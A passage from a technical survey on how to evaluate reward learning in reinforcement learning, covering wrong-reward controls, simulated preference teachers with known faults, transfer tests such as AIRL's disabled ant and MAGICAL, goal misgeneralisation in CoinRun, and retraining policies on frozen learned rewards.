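The choice of the five datasets is less well supported than the principle behind it. The two mazes and the traffic task pass easily, but HalfCheetah's random data have a degradation of 20.0%, right at the threshold. In the fifth dataset, a kitchen task, the true reward and the zero reward both gave a return of 0.3, yet the listed degradation is 25%, which rounding may explain. All these figures are averages of only three runs.

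Degradation can also be low because the algorithm learns poorly even with the true reward. On HalfCheetah, AWR with the true reward scored 4,096 from medium-quality data but only 468 from expert data, so it evidently failed to make good use of the expert data. An algorithm that cannot use the true reward will do about as well with a useless one. Experimenters should check that the true-reward agent performs well before concluding that an agent could learn the task from the data without a useful reward.

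### Why wrong rewards can work

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extended the control to misleading rewards. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, using rewards that were zero, random or the negative of the true reward. On Hopper, the negated reward penalises staying upright and moving forward. Yet when trained with this reward on the medium dataset, the ATAC algorithm kept the robot up for an average of 998 steps out of 1,000, compared with 457 in the recorded data.

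Li and colleagues attribute these scores to pessimism in the algorithms and a bias in the data. Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, meaning they assign low value to actions whose consequences the data do not cover, so the agent tries to stay within the recorded situations for as long as possible. On Hopper and a similar walking task, long recordings are mostly good ones because an episode ends when the robot falls. Staying within the data therefore means staying upright. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm can learn a near-optimal policy if either the reward is correct or the data have a favourable bias of this kind.

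HalfCheetah is a natural comparison because its episodes always last 1,000 steps. In most cases there, wrong rewards did at best about as well as BC. They also generally fell short on the Hopper and walking datasets that mixed several policies, because there were many ways to stay within the data.

Shin and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The average reward outperformed the zero reward on all five Hopper datasets, while on HalfCheetah which one did better varied. The average reward on Hopper is positive, so it rewards the agent for staying up, as a constant reward does in CartPole.

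For the wrong-reward runs on Hopper and the walking task, Li and colleagues deleted the transitions in which the robot fell. Without this step an agent could stay within the data by falling, so the deletion itself gives the algorithm information about the task. It also means that these runs should be compared with true-reward runs that had the same deletion. After training on expert data, an algorithm called CQL kept Hopper up for 907 steps with the true reward and only 19 with the zero reward, but the deletion caused this collapse, since CQL managed only 18 steps with the true reward and the falls deleted. For ATAC on the medium data, the true-reward run with the falls deleted lasted 840 steps, so its negated-reward run still counts as a success by this comparison.

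They also used the true return to select up to two settings per algorithm, separately for each dataset and reward, so the wrong-reward agents benefited from a little information about the true reward. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since there were at most four combinations to choose from, but someone without access to the true reward could not repeat the procedure.

Li and colleagues recommend reporting wrong-reward runs alongside ordinary ones, and use them to score a dataset's bias:

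$$\text{bias} = \frac{\hat J^{*}}{\max\big(\hat J^{*} - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random reward}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\, 0\big)},$$

where $\hat J^{*}$ is an estimate of the best return. If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three runs earns 20, the bias is 1.25. If the worst run earns 90, it is 10. The expert datasets for Hopper and the walking task had infinite bias under ATAC, because even its worst run matched the estimated optimum. The score depends on the algorithm as well as the data, so a dataset that is safe for comparing reward models with one optimiser may not be safe with another.

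Every policy is optimal for a zero reward, so ATAC chooses among them by favouring behaviour that is well recorded in the data. It would be a mistake to credit the resulting return to the reward, because it comes from the optimiser's bias and a zero reward contains no information about the task.

### Teachers with specified errors

Preference learning can also look better than it is when, as in DERAIL, the simulated judge is perfect. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around judges with known faults, using two simulated walking tasks and two tasks for a robot arm. Their basic judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, but scores each clip by

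$$\beta\sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t,$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $H$ the length of the clips and $\beta$ the judge's consistency. At $\beta = 0$ the judge guesses, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches perfect consistency. Here $\gamma$ discounts earlier steps, so that a judge with a low $\gamma$ attends mainly to the end of a clip. Six teachers result:

| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always chooses the higher true return |
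| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta=1$ |
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of the oracle's answers |
| Skip | Rejects pairs in which both clips are poor |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the returns are close |
| Myopic | Uses $\gamma=0.9$ |

The myopic teacher puts about 65% of the weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step clip. Each faulty teacher differs from the oracle in one respect, so a drop in performance has a known cause. Human judges presumably combine several faults, and Lee and colleagues note that one could build teachers that do too.

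The thresholds for Skip and Equal are 10% of the average return that the current policy would earn over the length of a clip. They therefore change as the agent learns, and the two teachers stay comparable across tasks with different reward scales. The stochastic teacher has no such adjustment. With $\beta=1$, it almost always chooses correctly when returns differ by 10, but only 52% of the time when they differ by 0.1. Results with this teacher on two tasks may therefore reflect different amounts of teacher error.

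Lee and colleagues also changed the baseline, dividing the return of the preference-trained agent by that of an agent trained on the true reward. Suppose an expert earns 1,000, reinforcement learning on the true reward earns 600, and preference learning earns 540. Preference learning then reaches 54% of the expert's return, but 90% of the return from training on the true reward. The second figure excludes much of the policy-learning error that both agents share. The remaining gap is not purely reward error, because the preference-trained policy had to follow a changing reward. The ratio also does not subtract the return of a random policy, so an agent that has learned nothing can score well above 0.

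PrefPPO is a version of DRLHP that uses PPO. PEBBLE reuses past experience after relabelling it with the latest learned reward. Both explored without any reward before the teacher first compared clips. PEBBLE did better in most environments, especially with the robot arm. Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often poorly with Mistake and Stochastic. On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, Skip and Equal were more useful than Oracle. Oracle has to pick a winner even when two clips are nearly the same, which may make the reward model overestimate small differences.

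B-Pref tests robustness to bad answers from the teacher, but Lee and colleagues report no run with a constant or random reward. They plot PEBBLE's learned reward against the true reward and find the two reasonably well aligned apart from scale. The plots use trajectories from a policy trained with the oracle teacher, so they do not show whether the learned reward is accurate on other trajectories or when it is learned from mistaken answers.

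*RIME* (2024), a method for learning from unreliable preferences, uses the Oracle, Equal and Mistake versions of these teachers, with the same 10% threshold for ties. The judge that Driss and colleagues used in 2025 resembles Equal, but it guesses when two clips are close instead of declaring a tie.

In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) reversed 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels in offline preference datasets for D4RL tasks. Their method rewards behaviour for resembling the preferred clips as a group, without fitting each comparison separately. Its returns were stable up to 20% errors, while competing methods' returns fell by as much as 73% on particular datasets. Every method got worse at 40%.

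Stable returns on D4RL are ambiguous evidence that a method resists bad labels. If an agent can succeed on a dataset with a useless reward, corrupting the labels will not hurt the agent, however inaccurate the reward model becomes. The competitors' losses suggest that the reward did matter on at least some of these datasets. Rajaram and colleagues also found that their learned rewards correlated better with the true rewards than the competitors' did at every error rate. This is more direct evidence that their method resists bad labels, because a favourable dataset can raise an agent's return without making its learned reward more accurate.

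## Testing in an environment that differs from the demonstrations

An agent can score well by repeating the expert's behaviour if the test environment is the same as in the demonstrations. Changing the environment makes this harder. For example, if a wall now blocks the expert's route, an agent that repeats the route fails, but an agent with the right reward can learn another way to the goal.

### Running the old policy or training a new one

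Researchers use "transfer" for two procedures. One is to run the trained policy in the new environment, without further learning, and record its return. The other is to train a policy from scratch in the new environment, using the learned reward.

Running the old policy in the new environment tests only the policy. If it fails, the learned reward may still be correct, because the policy may never have learned what to do in the new situations. Behavioural cloning (BC) can only be tested this way, because it doesn't learn a reward. Training a new policy on the learned reward tests the reward and the optimiser together. It also gives the agent experience of the new environment, which the old policy never had, so comparing one method's old policy with another method's new one is unfair.

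### The altered maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to learn rewards that still work after such changes, and tested it mainly by training new policies. Their simplest test used randomly generated environments with 16 states and four actions, where taking any action in one state gave a reward of 1. After they replaced all the transitions, a state-only reward learned by AIRL still led to optimal behaviour, while a reward that also depended on the action led to behaviour only slightly better than random. They computed the policies by value iteration, so poor optimisation can't explain the difference.

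In a larger test, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. A wall forces it to go round on the left during training and on the right afterwards. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently produced policies that reached the goal. The action-dependent rewards encouraged the agent to take its old path, which was now blocked.

The other large test used the ant, a simulated four-legged robot that learns to run. Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs for the test. The intact ant runs sideways, but the disabled one has to turn to face forwards and crawl with its hind legs. The table gives mean returns over five runs. GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method that scores whole trajectories.

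| Reward | Policy tested on the disabled ant | Return |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL (no reusable reward) | Old | −58.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action | New | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only | New | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-action | New | No forward movement |
| AIRL, state-only | New | 130.3 |
| True reward | New | 315.5 |

The fairest comparison is between the two versions of AIRL, because both trained a new policy. GAIL's policy was not retrained, so its low return is weak evidence against what GAIL learned. GAN-GCL performed poorly even on the original tasks, so the change of body may not explain its failure with the new one. Retraining on a bad reward can also be worse than not retraining. In the maze, new policies trained on GAN-GCL's rewards scored about −40 and −42, below the −29.9 of GAIL's unchanged policy.

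The disabled ant trained on AIRL's state-only reward still scored 185 points lower than the one trained on the true reward. Both agents used the same optimiser, TRPO, so reward error is a plausible explanation. But the learned reward may also have been harder to optimise, and the returns alone don't show whether it was.

Fu and colleagues found the opposite ranking on the ordinary ant benchmark, where the ant's body did not change. GAIL scored 1,359, AIRL with a state-action reward 1,239, and AIRL with a state-only reward 1,089. Someone who tested only on this benchmark would have chosen a method that failed to move the disabled ant forward.

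### Why a reward can depend on the old environment

The gap between the two versions of AIRL comes from potential shaping. If transitions are deterministic and the reward model sees only the state and the action, a shaped reward has the form

$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s),$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the state to which action $a$ led in the original environment. If the action now leads somewhere else, the learned reward still includes the potential of the old destination.

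A maze with one decision can show the damage. In the original maze, the start leads left to a corridor and right to a dead end. Moving from the corridor to the goal earns 10, and every other move earns 0. Let $\gamma = 1$ and let the potential of each state be the best return still available from it, which is 10 at the start and in the corridor and 0 elsewhere. The learned reward is then the advantage, which AIRL tends to learn if nothing restricts it.

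| Move | True reward | Shaped state-action reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start: left | 0 | 0 |
| Start: right | 0 | −10 |
| Corridor: on to the goal | 10 | 0 |
| Dead end: stay | 0 | 0 |

In the original maze, the shaped reward gives 0 for going left and −10 for going right, so the agent correctly goes left. If the experimenter swaps the corridor and the dead end, going left still totals 0 and going right still totals −10, so an agent that optimises this reward perfectly walks into the dead end. The reward error rises from 0 in the original maze to 10 in the new one.

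Shaping did harm because the reward model didn't receive the next state, so the reward for an action still included the value of the place that action used to reach. If the model had also received the next state, shaping would have done no harm. Going right would have earned 10 − 10 = 0, because it now leads to the corridor, and going left would have earned −10.

This mistake cannot occur with a state-only reward, because such a reward does not depend on the action. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward is also state-only, a state-only reward that explains optimal behaviour in one environment remains correct under any transitions. The proof requires chains of links to connect all the states in the original environment, where two states are linked if some third state can lead to either in one step.

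A state-only reward cannot represent a true reward that depends on the action, as in LargestSum. Restricting the reward to states may also make learning harder. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 1,840 with a state-action reward and 892 with a state-only one, even though the environment did not change.

### Repeating the ant experiment

Other researchers have had mixed results with the ant. *f-IRL* (2020), which presents a method that matches how often the expert visits each state, could not reproduce AIRL's reported performance with Fu and colleagues' code, so it compares its own results with the published figures for AIRL and GAIL. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that a variant of AIRL failed to relearn walking after a change to the ant's body. It suggests that the leg lengths Fu and colleagues chose may have made relearning easier.

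*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained AIRL with PPO, then trained new policies on its rewards with SAC, another reinforcement-learning algorithm. To reduce the chance that a good result was luck, the experiment used six versions of the reward from late in training for each task, with five runs per version. The new policies performed consistently well in the altered maze and on the altered ant. This makes it more likely that the earlier failures depended on the training procedure rather than on an inherent inability of AIRL's rewards to transfer.

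### MAGICAL

The maze and the ant each test one change, and the goals are as simple as "run forward". Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, built a suite with more varied goals and changes. A robot with a gripper moves among coloured blocks and goal regions in a flat workspace. Its eight tasks are:

- pushing a block to the opposite corner;
- driving into a goal region;
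- filling a region with blocks of its own colour;
- arranging blocks in a line;
- finding a duplicate of a given block;
- removing a block whose colour does not match its region;
- sorting blocks into clusters by colour;
- sorting blocks into clusters by shape.

All demonstrations of a task start from the same arrangement, and episodes have a fixed length. The score is 0 for doing nothing and 1 for a perfect demonstration. Each learner received ten human demonstrations per task and trained five times.

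Toyer and colleagues then ran the trained policies, without further learning, in seven altered versions of the tasks. The table gives average scores before and after each change, calculated from their results. Some changes don't apply to every task, so each before-and-after pair covers only the tasks where the change applies.

| Change | Tasks | BC | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction and motor strength | 8 | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.72 → 0.70 |
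| Small shifts in position | 8 | 0.64 → 0.56 | 0.72 → 0.69 |
| Block shapes | 7 | 0.61 → 0.52 | 0.68 → 0.60 |
| Colours | 8 | 0.64 → 0.39 | 0.72 → 0.27 |
| Positions of everything | 7 | 0.59 → 0.14 | 0.69 → 0.22 |
| Number of blocks, plus shape, colour and position | 6 | 0.55 → 0.08 | 0.63 → 0.09 |
| All applicable changes | 8 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.19 |

Randomising positions lowered scores more than any other single change. On the task with a mismatched block, for example, the agent drove through much the same forward arc wherever it started. Scores fell further when the number of blocks changed, but that version also moves and recolours the blocks, so it is unclear whether the number itself matters. Changes in friction and small shifts in position lowered scores only slightly, probably because roughly the same movements still work. A good score after such a change is therefore weak evidence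 that the agent has understood the task.

The averages don't show that the agents already scored poorly on some tasks before the environment changed. On clustering by colour, BC scored 0.16 and GAIL 0.12 before any change, so their scores of 0.01 with new colours are weak evidence about transfer. Clustering by shape is more informative because GAIL scored 0.44 with the original shapes and 0.01 with new ones, which required the robot to group the blocks differently.

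Common remedies helped only a little. Training on randomly shifted and rotated images made BC more robust to small changes in position. Training one network on all eight tasks often failed to improve transfer or made it worse, particularly with new colours, perhaps because the network used colour to tell the tasks apart.

These drops do not measure reward error, because BC has no reward and Toyer and colleagues did not train new policies on GAIL's classifier. The camera view alone could change the result substantially. When the robot had to drive into a goal region, GAIL scored 0.71 on new positions with a camera that followed the robot, and 0.08 with a fixed camera. With new colours, the fixed camera was better, at 0.95 against 0.40. The human demonstrators had the same goal in both cases. A policy with the moving camera could turn until the region was straight ahead and then drive forward,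 which works from many positions.

Toyer and colleagues chose arrangements from which a person should be able to infer the goal, but people have knowledge that the algorithms lack. Ten demonstrations from one arrangement fit many rewards, as do the demonstrations in InitShift. Even an algorithm that trained a new policy could therefore fail because the data were ambiguous.

### Labyrinth

Labyrinth, a maze benchmark by Gavenski and Rodrigues, uses separate layouts for training, validation and testing, and the software checks that no layout appears twice. The agent sees an image of the whole maze. In the main experiment, the start was always at the lower left and the goal at the upper right, so only the walls changed. Each set contained 100 five-by-five mazes.

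They compared six methods: BC, DAgger, GAIL, BCO, IUPE and SQIL. BCO learns from recordings without action labels, and IUPE does the same but adds exploration. SQIL gives the agent a reward of 1 for the expert's steps and 0 for its own. Methods that practised in the environment had access only to the training mazes. The table gives the percentage of mazes in which the agent reached the goal.

| Method | Training | Validation | Test |
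|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 37 | 6 | 2 |
| DAgger | 57 | 5 | 4 |
| GAIL | 61 | 9 | 3 |
| BCO | 70 | 2 | 3 |
| SQIL | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| IUPE | 75 | 21 | 5 |

No method reached the goal in more than 5% of the test mazes. IUPE reached it in 21% of the validation mazes, but almost none of that advantage carried over to the test set, which shows why a benchmark needs both sets. The test scores are too close to rank the methods, since a difference of two or three mazes in 100 could easily be chance. Gavenski and Rodrigues conclude that methods based on supervised learning generalise better than those related to IRL, but the table offers little support for this, as GAIL beat BC in all three sets.

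The training column shows that SQIL failed in 96% of the mazes it had practised in, so poor transfer isn't needed to explain its failure in other mazes. BC had not mastered its training mazes either, but with longer training or the larger network it solved all of them, and its test scores rose to the 34% and 53% reported earlier. Much of BC's original failure was therefore due to unfinished training, while the remaining gap between its training score of 100% and its best test score of 53% is a failure to generalise.

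Labyrinth would suit a test of learned rewards, although Gavenski and Rodrigues did not run one. Because each maze's transitions are known, an experimenter could freeze a reward model, apply it to an unseen maze and calculate the optimal policy exactly. This would give $J(\pi_{\text{learned}})$ for the new maze without policy-learning error. A model that rewarded only the goal tile would pass, even if the policy trained alongside it could not reach the goal.

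### Agents that had the true reward and still failed

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used PPO to train agents on this true reward for 200 million steps, using 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

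One would expect the same behaviour from an algorithm that had wrongly inferred "reach the end" from demonstrations. But these agents had received the true reward, so the reward error was zero and all the regret was policy-learning error. Because the agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end, Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation rather than a failure of capability, in which the agent can no longer do anything sensible.

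The success rate can hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the end often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. According to the paper, a plausible explanation for this small advantage is that the agent was better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

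The cause lies in the training levels, where the coin was always at the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result from spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, after which the agent could find coins anywhere. A little variation is not always enough. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese within a region at the upper right, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

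PPO also trains a critic, a network that predicts future reward and guides the policy's updates. The critic assigned high value to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall at the end permeable. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall in all 114 cases. The policy had thus learned to move right, while the critic had learned something closer to "reach the wall". The reward was for the coin, so even a correct reward does not ensure that the networks trained on it respond to the right feature.

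Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to distinguish the two kinds of failure. They calculate whether a trajectory is more likely to come from an agent pursuing a goal or from a device that responds to its observations in a fixed way. In a small grid world, they gave the goal-directed explanation a probability of 0.9999 for trajectories that headed for the wrong place and 0.07 for trajectories that mostly wandered. They constructed these trajectories by hand, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The method also can't identify where the wrong goal came from, because a policy that successfully optimised a wrong learned reward would look goal-directed too.

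### The control that decides

Suppose an algorithm learns a reward from demonstrations of CoinRun with the coin at the end of the level, and its policy ignores the coin when it is moved. The learned reward may be for reaching the wall, or it may be for collecting the coin and the policy may have misgeneralised. To find out which, an experimenter has to freeze the learned reward and train a new policy on it in levels where the coin has been moved. If the new policy collects the coin, the learned reward was adequate in those levels and the failure came from the old policy.

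If the new policy fails, the experimenter also needs a policy trained on the true reward in the same levels, with the same optimiser and amount of training. Running an old policy trained on the true reward shows whether the change in environment is enough to make a policy fail even with no reward error. The table applies when the policy trained alongside the learned reward has failed in the new environment.

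| Old policy, true reward | New policy, learned reward | New policy, true reward | Likely cause of the original failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | The policy did not generalise |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | The policy was poorly trained alongside the reward |
| Either | Fails | Succeeds | The learned reward is wrong or hard to optimise |
| Either | Fails | Fails | Undetermined, because the optimiser may be too weak |

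When only the new policy trained on the learned reward fails, the experimenter can score both new policies with the learned reward to help identify the cause. If the successful policy scores lower, the learned reward ranks the wrong behaviour above the right one, and a better optimiser would not fix the failure. If it scores higher, the optimiser failed to find a policy that was better even by the learned reward, so at least part of the failure is policy-learning error.

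Fu and colleagues trained two new policies for the disabled ant, with true returns of 130.3 and 315.5, but they do not report the better policy's score under AIRL's reward. That score would help show whether the 185-point gap came from the reward or from the optimiser.

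## Freezing the learned reward: scoring old policies and training new ones

An experimenter could have computed the missing score in the ant experiment just by running the better policy for a few episodes and adding up AIRL's reward. The same check works for any learned reward once it is frozen, meaning that it is no longer updated. Training a new policy on the frozen reward takes far more computation, but it can reveal faults that the check misses.

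### Two policies under two rewards

Suppose the expert's true return is 10 and the learner's is 4. The experimenter adds up the learned reward for each policy, using episodes of equal length so that a constant added to the reward at every step cannot change the ranking.

If the learned return is 12 for the learner and 8 for the expert, the learned reward ranks the worse policy higher. Weak optimisation is then a poor explanation for the learner's low true return, because the learner scores higher than the expert on the quantity that training maximised. This shows only that the reward misranks these two policies. A third policy might have a learned return of 15 and a true return of 10, which would make the reward error zero, but neither score gives any reason to expect such a coincidence.

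If the learned return is instead 8 for the learner and 12 for the expert, optimisation certainly fell short, because the expert's policy has a higher learned return. The reward may still be wrong, since a third policy might have a learned return of 15 and a true return of 0. The reward error would then be 10 − 0 = 10 and the policy-learning error 0 − 4 = −4, so a better optimiser would lower the agent's true return.

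In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used this comparison to find out why policies trained on learned rewards behaved badly. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, they recorded 324 trajectories from an expert, replacing between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. They compared every pair by true return, which gave 52,326 preferences. They then fitted a reward model to these preferences and trained one policy on it and another on the true reward, each for a million steps.

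In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the policy trained on the learned reward and the second for the policy trained on the true reward. The policy results are averages over three seeds.

| Task | New pairs ranked correctly | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
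| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In all three tasks the learned reward scored the worse policy higher, even though it had ranked over 90% of unseen pairs correctly. Its errors were on behaviour that the comparisons did not cover. In the Reacher data, faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher reward, so the agent folded its arm and spun at speeds not found in the data. In Feeding, most trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a low signed distance between spoon and mouth, so it scored a spoon behind the person's head higher than one at the mouth.

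On HalfCheetah the comparison pointed the other way once there were enough data:

| Preferences | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 780 | 1,608 / 1,101 | 1,627 / 3,447 |
| 7,140 | 684 / 676 | 2,968 / 3,447 |
| 52,326 | 191 / 816 | 1,237 / 3,447 |

True returns fell when the dataset grew from 7,140 to 52,326 preferences, but the reward learned from the largest dataset ranks the better policy far above the one that training produced. The lower returns alone therefore don't show that the added preferences damaged the reward. Tien and colleagues blame the reinforcement learning and expect that better tuning would fix it. They are probably right, since the true reward depends mainly on forward speed, which the reward model could observe directly. But the two scores alone don't prove it, because a third policy could still exploit the learned reward.

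In another experiment on Feeding, with the true reward as a control, Tien and colleagues hid the information about the food. The policy trained on the reward learned without it brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, succeeding in only 4% of episodes. A policy trained on the true reward, also without that information, succeeded in 99%. The agent could therefore learn the task from what it observed, and the first policy failed because the missing information made the learned reward worse.

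### Training from scratch on a frozen reward

Scoring existing policies can reveal an exploit only if one of them uses it. Training a new policy on the frozen reward may expose others, because the optimiser searches for whatever behaviour scores highest under that reward. This new policy is called the relearner. The policy trained alongside the reward is called the sampler, because its episodes supply the data.

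A sampler can do well even if its final reward could not train another agent. During joint training, the reward only has to correct the current policy's mistakes. Later updates may erase that correction after the sampler has changed its behaviour, whereas the relearner gets only the final reward. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, argue that a method with this problem has learned a policy and not really a reward. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward with a stronger algorithm, but hardly at all to someone who needs one agent for one environment.

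In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran an early version of the test on nine video games. Their agents first imitated recorded human play, then learned from preferences, which in most experiments came from a simulated judge that used the game's score. For each game, they froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it. The new agents were not significantly better than the original agents in any game, and were much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, even though one would expect training to be easier when the reward no longer changes.

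Ibarz and colleagues also tracked both returns during retraining, and in the failures they plotted, the learned return rose while the game score collapsed. The agents had found loopholes in the learned reward. If they had instead explored poorly and never found the rewarding states, their return would have been low under both measures. Because the reward was frozen, it got none of the corrections that new comparisons supply during joint training.

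They had listed four possible causes of a low score. The reward model might fit the judgements badly, the agent might fail to maximise the learned reward, the judge might mislabel clips, or the judge might want something other than a high score. A simulated judge removes the last two. They ruled out a bad fit because learned and true rewards were reasonably well aligned in most games, over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. Retraining exposed a fifth cause, which is that a reward model can fit its data well and still be wrong about states the data don't cover. The alignment plots came from successful policies, so they could not show this error.

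### Better samplers, worse relearners

McKinney and colleagues focused on retraining. They used the seals version of HalfCheetah, in which the observations contain everything the true reward depends on. In every run, a simulated judge made 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, spread over 50 rounds of data collection. The sampler's total training varied between runs from 1 million to 8 million steps, or from about 20,000 to 160,000 steps between rounds. For each amount of sampler training, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each reward, with the same algorithm and settings as the sampler.

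More training improved the samplers but made the relearners worse. An experimenter who reported only the sampler's return, as most papers do, would have picked the training budget that gave the least reusable reward.

With 8 million steps, the sampler ran well for most of the data collection, so the judge mostly compared good clips with other good clips. With 1 million steps, the clips covered the whole range from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the high-budget reward models overfitted to good behaviour and gave poor guidance to a relearner, which starts out behaving randomly.

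If this explanation is correct, the failures may not count as reward error. A reward could score the sampler's running above all other behaviour and still give an untrained policy no useful signal for improving. The reward error would then be zero, and the relearner's whole loss would be policy-learning error. Alternatively, the relearner may have found bad behaviour that the reward scores above running. Scoring the sampler and the relearner under the frozen reward would distinguish the two cases, but the published comparison uses true returns. The relearners trained on low-budget rewards do show that the optimiser could learn HalfCheetah from some learned rewards.

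### Spurious rewards in a gridworld

The second main experiment by McKinney and colleagues avoids this ambiguity because it uses exact planning to compute the relearner's policy, which is "soft-optimal" and so retains a little randomness. A 20-by-20 grid has an inner and an outer room, joined by a gap two cells wide, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. Over 20 seeds with a single reward network, some relearners did substantially better than their samplers, and almost as many did substantially worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers' performance hardly changed, so the ensemble's benefit would not have been visible from sampler returns alone.

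The samplers had spent most of their time in the inner room, so the data barely constrained the reward in the outer one. A single network sometimes gave an outer cell a higher reward than any inner cell, and the planner went to it. Averaging several networks makes such errors rarer. Suppose a network's error in an unvisited cell has a standard deviation of 5, and a cell outranks the inner room if its error is at least 10. With one network, about 2.3% of cells qualify, or four or five in a room of 200, and one is enough to misdirect the planner. If five networks have independent errors, the standard deviation of their average is $5/\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$, and an error of at least 10 occurs in only about 4 cells in a million.

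Real networks trained on similar data make correlated errors, so the gain will usually be smaller. Driss and colleagues found that their separate reward models became too similar to produce varied behaviour. McKinney and colleagues warn that what helps in small experiments may not help in large ones.

### When a less accurate reward does no harm

In a simpler ten-by-ten grid, the agent starts in one corner and earns 10 for reaching another. McKinney and colleagues found that longer sampler training at first improved both samplers and relearners, then both levelled off. They also measured EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores scale and potential shaping. After 400,000 steps, the learned rewards moved further from the true reward by this measure, but the relearners performed no worse. This can happen when a reward becomes less accurate on average but the best route stays the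 same.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small world the sampler either finds the best policy for the current reward or explores too little and fails completely, which would rule out the gradual decline seen in HalfCheetah. The planner may be another reason, because it considers every route at once and so doesn't need a reward that guides it from its first random steps.

EPIC distance also depends on the data used to compute it. Tien and colleagues compared two rewards learned for the Feeding task, one from an inconsistent simulated judge and one from a perfect judge. The inconsistent judge's reward was closer to the true reward on the kind of data used for reward learning (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the states that policies visited during reinforcement learning (0.164 against 0.130). The second comparison is more relevant to retraining, but an experimenter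 can only collect those states by training a policy.

### Rewards learned from demonstrations

In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found similar failures in IRL. They gave the algorithm 100 expert trajectories for each of several simulated robots, then trained new policies on the final reward in the same environment. On Ant, the return was negative. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, the new policies stopped improving well short of the expert.

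The paper attributes the failure to how modern IRL saves time. Classical algorithms solve the whole reinforcement-learning problem again after each reward update, which repeatedly tests whether the reward can produce a good policy. Newer ones alternate small updates to the reward and the policy, and never retrain the policy from scratch. The baseline in these experiments was built on GAIL, which is not designed to produce a reusable reward, so its failure is less surprising than a failure of AIRL would have been.

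Sapora and colleagues made three main fixes. They kept trajectories from all earlier policies so that the classifier would not forget what it had learned about them. They trained five classifiers and five policies in parallel and averaged the classifiers' outputs. They also occasionally reset a policy to random weights, with a probability that declined during training. New policies trained on the resulting rewards did much better, though learning remained slow on Walker and Ant.

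They also measured the correlation between learned and true rewards on states that the learner visited:

| Version | One learner | Five learners |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Standard IRL with old trajectories kept | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Standard IRL with resets | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| All repairs | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| All repairs except resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Resets made the largest difference. This is plausible because after each reset the current reward is used to train an untrained policy, as in the retraining test. Resets also bring clumsy behaviour back into the data, and McKinney and colleagues suspected that a shortage of such data had caused their failures on HalfCheetah. However, the correlations are only indirect evidence, because potential shaping can lower them without changing the optimal policy.

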